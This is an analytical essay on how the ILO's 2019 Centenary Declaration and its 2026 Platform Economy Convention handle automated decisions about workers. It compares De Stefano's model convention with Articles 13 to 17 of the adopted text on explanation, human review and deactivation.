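The International Labour Conference adopted the ILO Centenary Declaration for the Future of Work on 21 June 2019, five months after the Global Commission reported. Unlike the report, it had the agreement of the ILO's governments, employers and workers. It does not contain the phrase "human-in-command" or any rule about who should take decisions affecting workers.

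The delegates did keep the Global Commission's broader "human-centred approach", which sounds similar but means putting people's needs and rights at the centre of economic and social policy. They called for using technology to achieve decent work, including through social dialogue, the ILO's term for discussion and negotiation among governments, employers and workers. They also called for policies that ensure "appropriate privacy and personal data protection", but listed these among ways to promote growth and employment, not in the part on protecting workers. A government could satisfy this call with an ordinary data protection law.

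The Universal Labour Guarantee fared better. A draft released on 13 May still named it, according to the International Cooperative Alliance's *ILO Centenary Declaration* (2019). The final text drops the name, but most of the content is recognizable. It says that all workers should enjoy adequate protection, taking into account their fundamental rights, an adequate minimum wage, limits on working time, and safety and health. The living wage became a minimum wage, however, and "taking into account" is weak language.

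The reason human command disappeared is harder to establish. The labour scholar Tonia Novitz saw the Global Commission's report as significant resistance to economic orthodoxy. Silva (2022), in *The ILO and the future of work*, argues that business representatives and right-wing populist governments then turned the agenda towards employers' interests during the negotiations. Silva's account is consistent with the omission, but it does not show that employers or governments objected to the phrase, or even that anyone proposed including it. Unions may have had other priorities. During the talks, Sharan Burrow, the ITUC's general secretary, publicly asked for a floor of rights for all workers and binding rules on violence and harassment, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Unions globally protest in demand of an ILO declaration* (2019).

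Including the phrase would not have created a legal duty, since an ILO declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, but it could still have had some effect through trade agreements. Jakovleski (2019), a researcher at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, pointed out that nearly 70% of the trade agreements that cite ILO instruments in their labour provisions refer to the ILO's 1998 declaration on fundamental rights. Such agreements can provide for dispute settlement and sanctions, which the ILO lacks. He suggested that future agreements could cite the Centenary Declaration in the same way. If they do, they will incorporate its general language on privacy and platform work, but no requirement that a person decide whether a worker keeps a job.

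## From the recommendation to the 2026 platform work convention

The ILO's first binding rules on automated decisions came out of negotiations on platform work. In March 2023 its Governing Body, which sets the agenda of the annual Conference, decided to start work on a standard, according to a timeline from ITCILO. A committee of governments, employers and workers discussed it in June 2025 and June 2026.

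In 2025 the committee voted 1,480 to 1,064 for a binding Convention with a Recommendation, according to *Is this a giant leap in the making?*, an article by the international cooperative organization CICOPA. (The totals exceed the number of delegates because ILO committees weight votes so that the three groups count equally.) After 26 sittings, the committee had agreed on definitions, scope and only one provision on automated systems.

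Most of the rules on algorithms were therefore still open in June 2026. Negotiators settled the text on 11 June, after nearly two weeks of meetings and a full night of talks (Dawn, *World’s first gig work treaty heads towards ILO approval*). The Conference adopted it the next day by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among those voting against, and the United Kingdom, Argentina and Chile among those abstaining.

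The spokespersons for employers and workers had negotiated several articles in private, with only the committee's chair present, including Articles 14, 15 and 17, which cover the use of automated systems, the review of their decisions, and deactivation. In their closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the EU and its member states called it "unacceptable" to present governments with a settled text that they would have to ratify and apply.

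The committee also ran out of time to finish the Recommendation, which would have given governments more detailed guidance. This is a serious loss because the treaty relies heavily on the word "appropriate", and the Recommendation could have explained what that required. The EU asked the Governing Body to return to the Recommendation as soon as possible.

The Convention enters into force twelve months after two states register their ratifications, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. EU governments said they would first examine whether their laws needed to change. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a news item from BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.

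### De Stefano's draft convention

In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) discloses that the ITUC asked him to draft a model convention. At its request, he also gave technical help during the negotiations to the Workers' Group, which represents workers at the Conference. He published this analysis a week after the vote and stresses that it gives only his personal views. It is well informed, but in it he argues for the interpretation that workers' organizations would want courts and governments to adopt.

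De Stefano finished his model, *Platform Workers Convention*, at the beginning of 2023, and Social Europe posted it in 2025. The ITUC and a network of workers' lawyers had commissioned it. Articles 8 to 11 deal with algorithmic management. Their provisions on bargaining go well beyond his 2018 rules.

Under Article 8, a platform could not introduce an algorithmic management system, or significantly revise one, without the agreement of workers' representatives. If they could not agree, the platform could ask a public authority, which could permit the change only if the platform met the convention's standards. In a note, De Stefano explains that he wanted more than consultation. He criticizes the EU's directive, then still a draft, for letting platforms introduce such systems once they had informed and consulted workers.

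Article 9 would require platforms to disclose what their systems monitor, the main parameters and the weight of each, and the grounds for suspending workers or refusing to pay them. Platforms could not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect any data while a worker was not working or offering to work.

Article 10 required human oversight of all decisions affecting working conditions. Platforms and workers' representatives would jointly assess the systems' effects at least once a year. If they found a risk to health or fundamental rights that the platform could not avoid, it would have to stop using the system immediately. Anyone overseeing a decision would have the power to reverse it, and the platform could not punish them for doing so, a protection the 2018 rules lacked.

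Article 11 entitled workers to an explanation no later than the day a decision took effect, and to a contact person they could discuss it with. A worker still dissatisfied could ask for a review and would receive a reasoned reply within a week, half the time the EU directive allows. If the decision had infringed the worker's rights, the platform would have to correct it or pay compensation.

So De Stefano's own draft also used review on request. In 2018 he had demanded that a person examine every penalty before it takes effect, but the draft had no explicit rule requiring this. Article 10 did not specify when the overseer had to act. Another article aimed to give platform workers the same procedures before dismissal as other workers in their country, which would help only where national law had such procedures. A union could still have insisted on prior human review when negotiating over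 a system under Article 8.

### What survived in Articles 13, 14, 16 and 17

The final text, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), keeps a duty to inform. Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers' representatives, and workers themselves before they start, about the use of automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work. The article covers self-employed workers as well as employees. But it does not require platforms to disclose the parameters or their weights, so a courier might learn that an app scores riders without learning that refusing orders lowers the score.

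The Convention does not require platforms to get anyone's agreement before introducing an automated system. Article 14 requires states to take "appropriate measures" to ensure "responsible use" of such systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work. These rights include collective bargaining, so De Stefano argues that states must promote bargaining over how the systems affect pay, shifts and discipline. He calls this approach "decent work by design", by analogy with the data protection rule that engineers should build in privacy from the start.

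His argument is reasonable, since Article 3 requires states to promote the right to bargain throughout the platform economy. But his draft made a platform wait for an agreement or a permit before using the system, whereas Article 14 lets it start while the union is still asking for a meeting. The convention also omits the joint yearly assessment and the duty to stop using a dangerous system. It keeps only a general duty, in Article 4, to take account of the need to assess occupational risks.

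Article 16 lets workers ask to see, correct and erase their personal data. It also bars platforms from reusing data in ways that conflict with the rights in the Convention. The Convention omits the draft's list of forbidden data, but De Stefano thinks that platforms are still barred from using data to identify union organizers, because that would violate freedom of association. This seems right, but it is harder to find anything in the Convention that would stop an app from inferring a driver's mood.

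Article 17 requires states to prohibit deactivation on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". This may add little in a country whose law lets a company end a self-employed person's contract for almost any reason. De Stefano therefore reads "unlawful" broadly, to include arbitrary deactivations that breach general principles such as good faith. The French and Spanish texts in the ILO's trilingual *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) are equally authoritative but support his reading less, because they use "illégal" and "ilegales", which are closer to "illegal". An amended version of his draft, the ILAW Network's *Decent Work for Platform Workers Convention*, would have protected workers against termination "without a valid reason", a clearer test.

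### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 comes closest to the human-in-command principle. It entitles workers, only on request and "without unreasonable delay", to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. On the same terms, it entitles them to a review, "as appropriate", of decisions that withhold money due to them, suspend or deactivate their account, or end their engagement. In applying both rights, states must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement".

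The article does not require that a person carry out the review or that the reviewer be able to reverse the decision, and it sets no deadline for the platform to reply. "As appropriate" might mean that the form of review can vary, or that some deactivations need no review. A platform could argue that it has enough human involvement if an employee designs the review software and checks a sample of its results.

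De Stefano reads the article more strictly. He argues that "review" must mean meaningful human review, in which a person can consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome where appropriate. In his view, running the same data through the same logic again would not be a real review.

His argument that a person must take part is persuasive, because the requirement of human involvement would otherwise achieve very little. The French and Spanish texts support him, since both refer to human "intervention", which suggests that someone acts in the case. In its closing statement, the EU also welcomed a "principle of human review". His case for a power to reverse the decision is weaker, because he derives it mainly from what a review ought to be.

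The closed talks make this harder to resolve. De Stefano accepts that interpreters must rely mainly on the text, because the record of how the negotiators reached it is thin. What governments said in committee when they first saw the wording may carry some weight, but he considers later statements in the Conference plenary less direct evidence. The European Union labelled its closing statement as one for the plenary, so by his standard it does not help him much.

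The article's opening words also limit it to decisions "generated" by an automated system, whereas De Stefano's draft covered decisions "taken or supported" by one. A platform could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve each deactivation, as it could with the word "solely" in the GDPR, so national laws should also cover decisions that software recommends.

### A driver with a high fraud score

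Suppose a ride-hailing driver finds that the platform has closed her account. A fault in her phone made its recorded location keep jumping, and the software gave her a high fraud score because drivers who fake trips can produce the same pattern.

De Stefano's 2018 rules would require a person to examine the score before the account closed. The reviewer could ask the driver about the jumps, and the driver would keep earning in the meantime. The reviewer and the platform would both be legally accountable for the decision. The platform would already have disclosed and negotiated the criteria. De Stefano wrote these rules mainly with employers in mind, but his human rights argument would extend them to a self-employed driver.

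The Global Commission's 2019 principle would let a platform close a worker's account first and have a manager confirm the decision later, and it gives the worker no right to be told why.

Under Article 15, software can close a worker's account, and nobody has to look at the case until she asks. She can then demand a written explanation and, where "appropriate", a review. De Stefano thinks the explanation should name any fraud indicators that influenced the decision. If she normally earns $600 a week, a two-week wait costs her $1,200. The Convention sets no deadline in days and does not specify who bears the loss, although Article 21 requires states to give workers access to effective remedies.

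The platform could fairly object that a full explanation of its fraud signals would help real fraudsters, and that Article 24 requires states to protect commercially sensitive information. De Stefano answers that this cannot excuse secrecy in every case, a point he says Mexico's government made in the negotiations. The platform could at least tell the driver that her location data caused the closure, without publishing the threshold.

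A platform may also need to act at once, for example if a thief is using a driver's account to pick up passengers. That justifies a short suspension before anyone has checked, but not leaving the check until the driver complains, because the platform could send every automatic suspension to a member of staff within a day. A state can require this when it implements the Convention, since the ILO's Constitution protects national rules that are more favourable to workers.

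### How employers, unions and critics saw it

According to Human Rights Watch, employers' representatives and a small number of governments wanted more flexible and less prescriptive rules. *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), from the World Employment Confederation, the trade body for staffing agencies, gives some of the reasons. It argues that a global standard could be redundant or even contradict existing law, because platforms differ widely, many countries already have rules, and courts keep setting new precedents.

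This argument has some force, because a detailed rule would have to suit both a dog-walking app and a website for labelling data. It is weaker for deactivation, which cuts off the worker's income whatever the platform sells. The employers got much of the flexibility they wanted. States can implement the Convention through laws, collective agreements or court decisions, and where special problems arise they can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting both sides. Employers hold about a quarter of the votes at the Conference, and only 44 delegates voted against or abstained, so most employer delegates presumably supported the result.

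Monica Tepfer, who negotiated for the ITUC, called the Convention "unquestionably" a victory in *Right to a Human Decision* (2026), an interview with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. She argued that compromise had given the text legitimacy, and that its flexible clauses concern the methods states use and do not let them dilute workers' rights. She also expects unions to use the Convention to demand bargaining over automated systems. The interview's title overstates what Article 15 provides, though Tepfer herself referred more accurately to human involvement in the review.

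Some of the sharpest criticism concerned the March 2026 draft, before the final talks. Privacy International (2026) and other campaign groups urged negotiators to "restore and strengthen the binding core" of the text. IT for Change's *Joint Statement on the ILO Convention on decent work* (2026) objected to weak duties on transparency, explanation and ways to contest decisions, and to the lack of binding limits on surveillance. Much of this still applies to the adopted text, which does not require platforms to disclose their parameters and has no list of forbidden data. Privacy International nevertheless welcomed the adopted Convention for recognizing the need for transparency, accountability and rights over data.

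In *The ILO Platform Labor Convention and Data Work*, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026) raised a problem specific to online work. They wanted broader human review when a client or platform rejects a task, whether the worker has finished all or only part of it. Article 15 covers the non-payment of "any amount due", but a platform could argue that nothing is due for rejected work. De Stefano's draft would at least have barred clients and platforms from keeping work they had rejected.

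### Whether the safeguards should cover other workers

Convention No. 193 does not cover a warehouse picker whose employer uses similar software, because the employer is not a digital labour platform. The legal blog post from Wolters Kluwer argues that explanation and human review should become a benchmark for other workplaces, because workers need these safeguards wherever software strongly influences a decision about their livelihood and they do not know what data or criteria it used. The Domestic Workers Convention of 2011 is a precedent, since the ILO later addressed some of the concerns it covered for workers more generally.

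The post also accepts, drawing on the labour lawyer David Cabrelli, that the same rule need not suit all ordinary workplaces, because they may already have appeal procedures and software may play a smaller part in their decisions. This matters particularly for dismissal. An ILO Convention of 1982 already gives employees a chance to answer allegations about their conduct or performance before they are dismissed, unless the employer cannot reasonably be expected to offer it. In countries that apply this rule, Article 15 would be a useful addition for explaining scores but a poor replacement for the hearing before dismissal. Where employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, even a right to an explanation afterwards would be an improvement.

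ILO Director-General Gilbert Houngbo discussed AI across the whole economy in his report to the same Conference, *A moment of choice* (2026). He warned that AI-powered decisions can affect pay and working time, which managers and workers normally negotiate. He also feared that heavy reliance on automated systems could erode people's reasoning and empathy, and that organizing work around "compliance with machine directives" could lead to stress and unfair treatment. He wrote that a human-centred approach must protect the exercise of human capabilities as well as jobs and rights. On this view, human control helps maintain people's judgment as well as correct errors, since a manager who only approves scores may gradually lose the ability to judge them.

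Village Voice News (2026) reported that Houngbo presented the Conference with an agenda based on rights, employment and skills, social protection and social dialogue. In the report, he wrote that existing ILO standards, including those on termination of employment, remain highly relevant to AI. He added that the ILO should stay open to considering whether new challenges call for "additional guidance", a much weaker commitment than proposing to negotiate a second convention.
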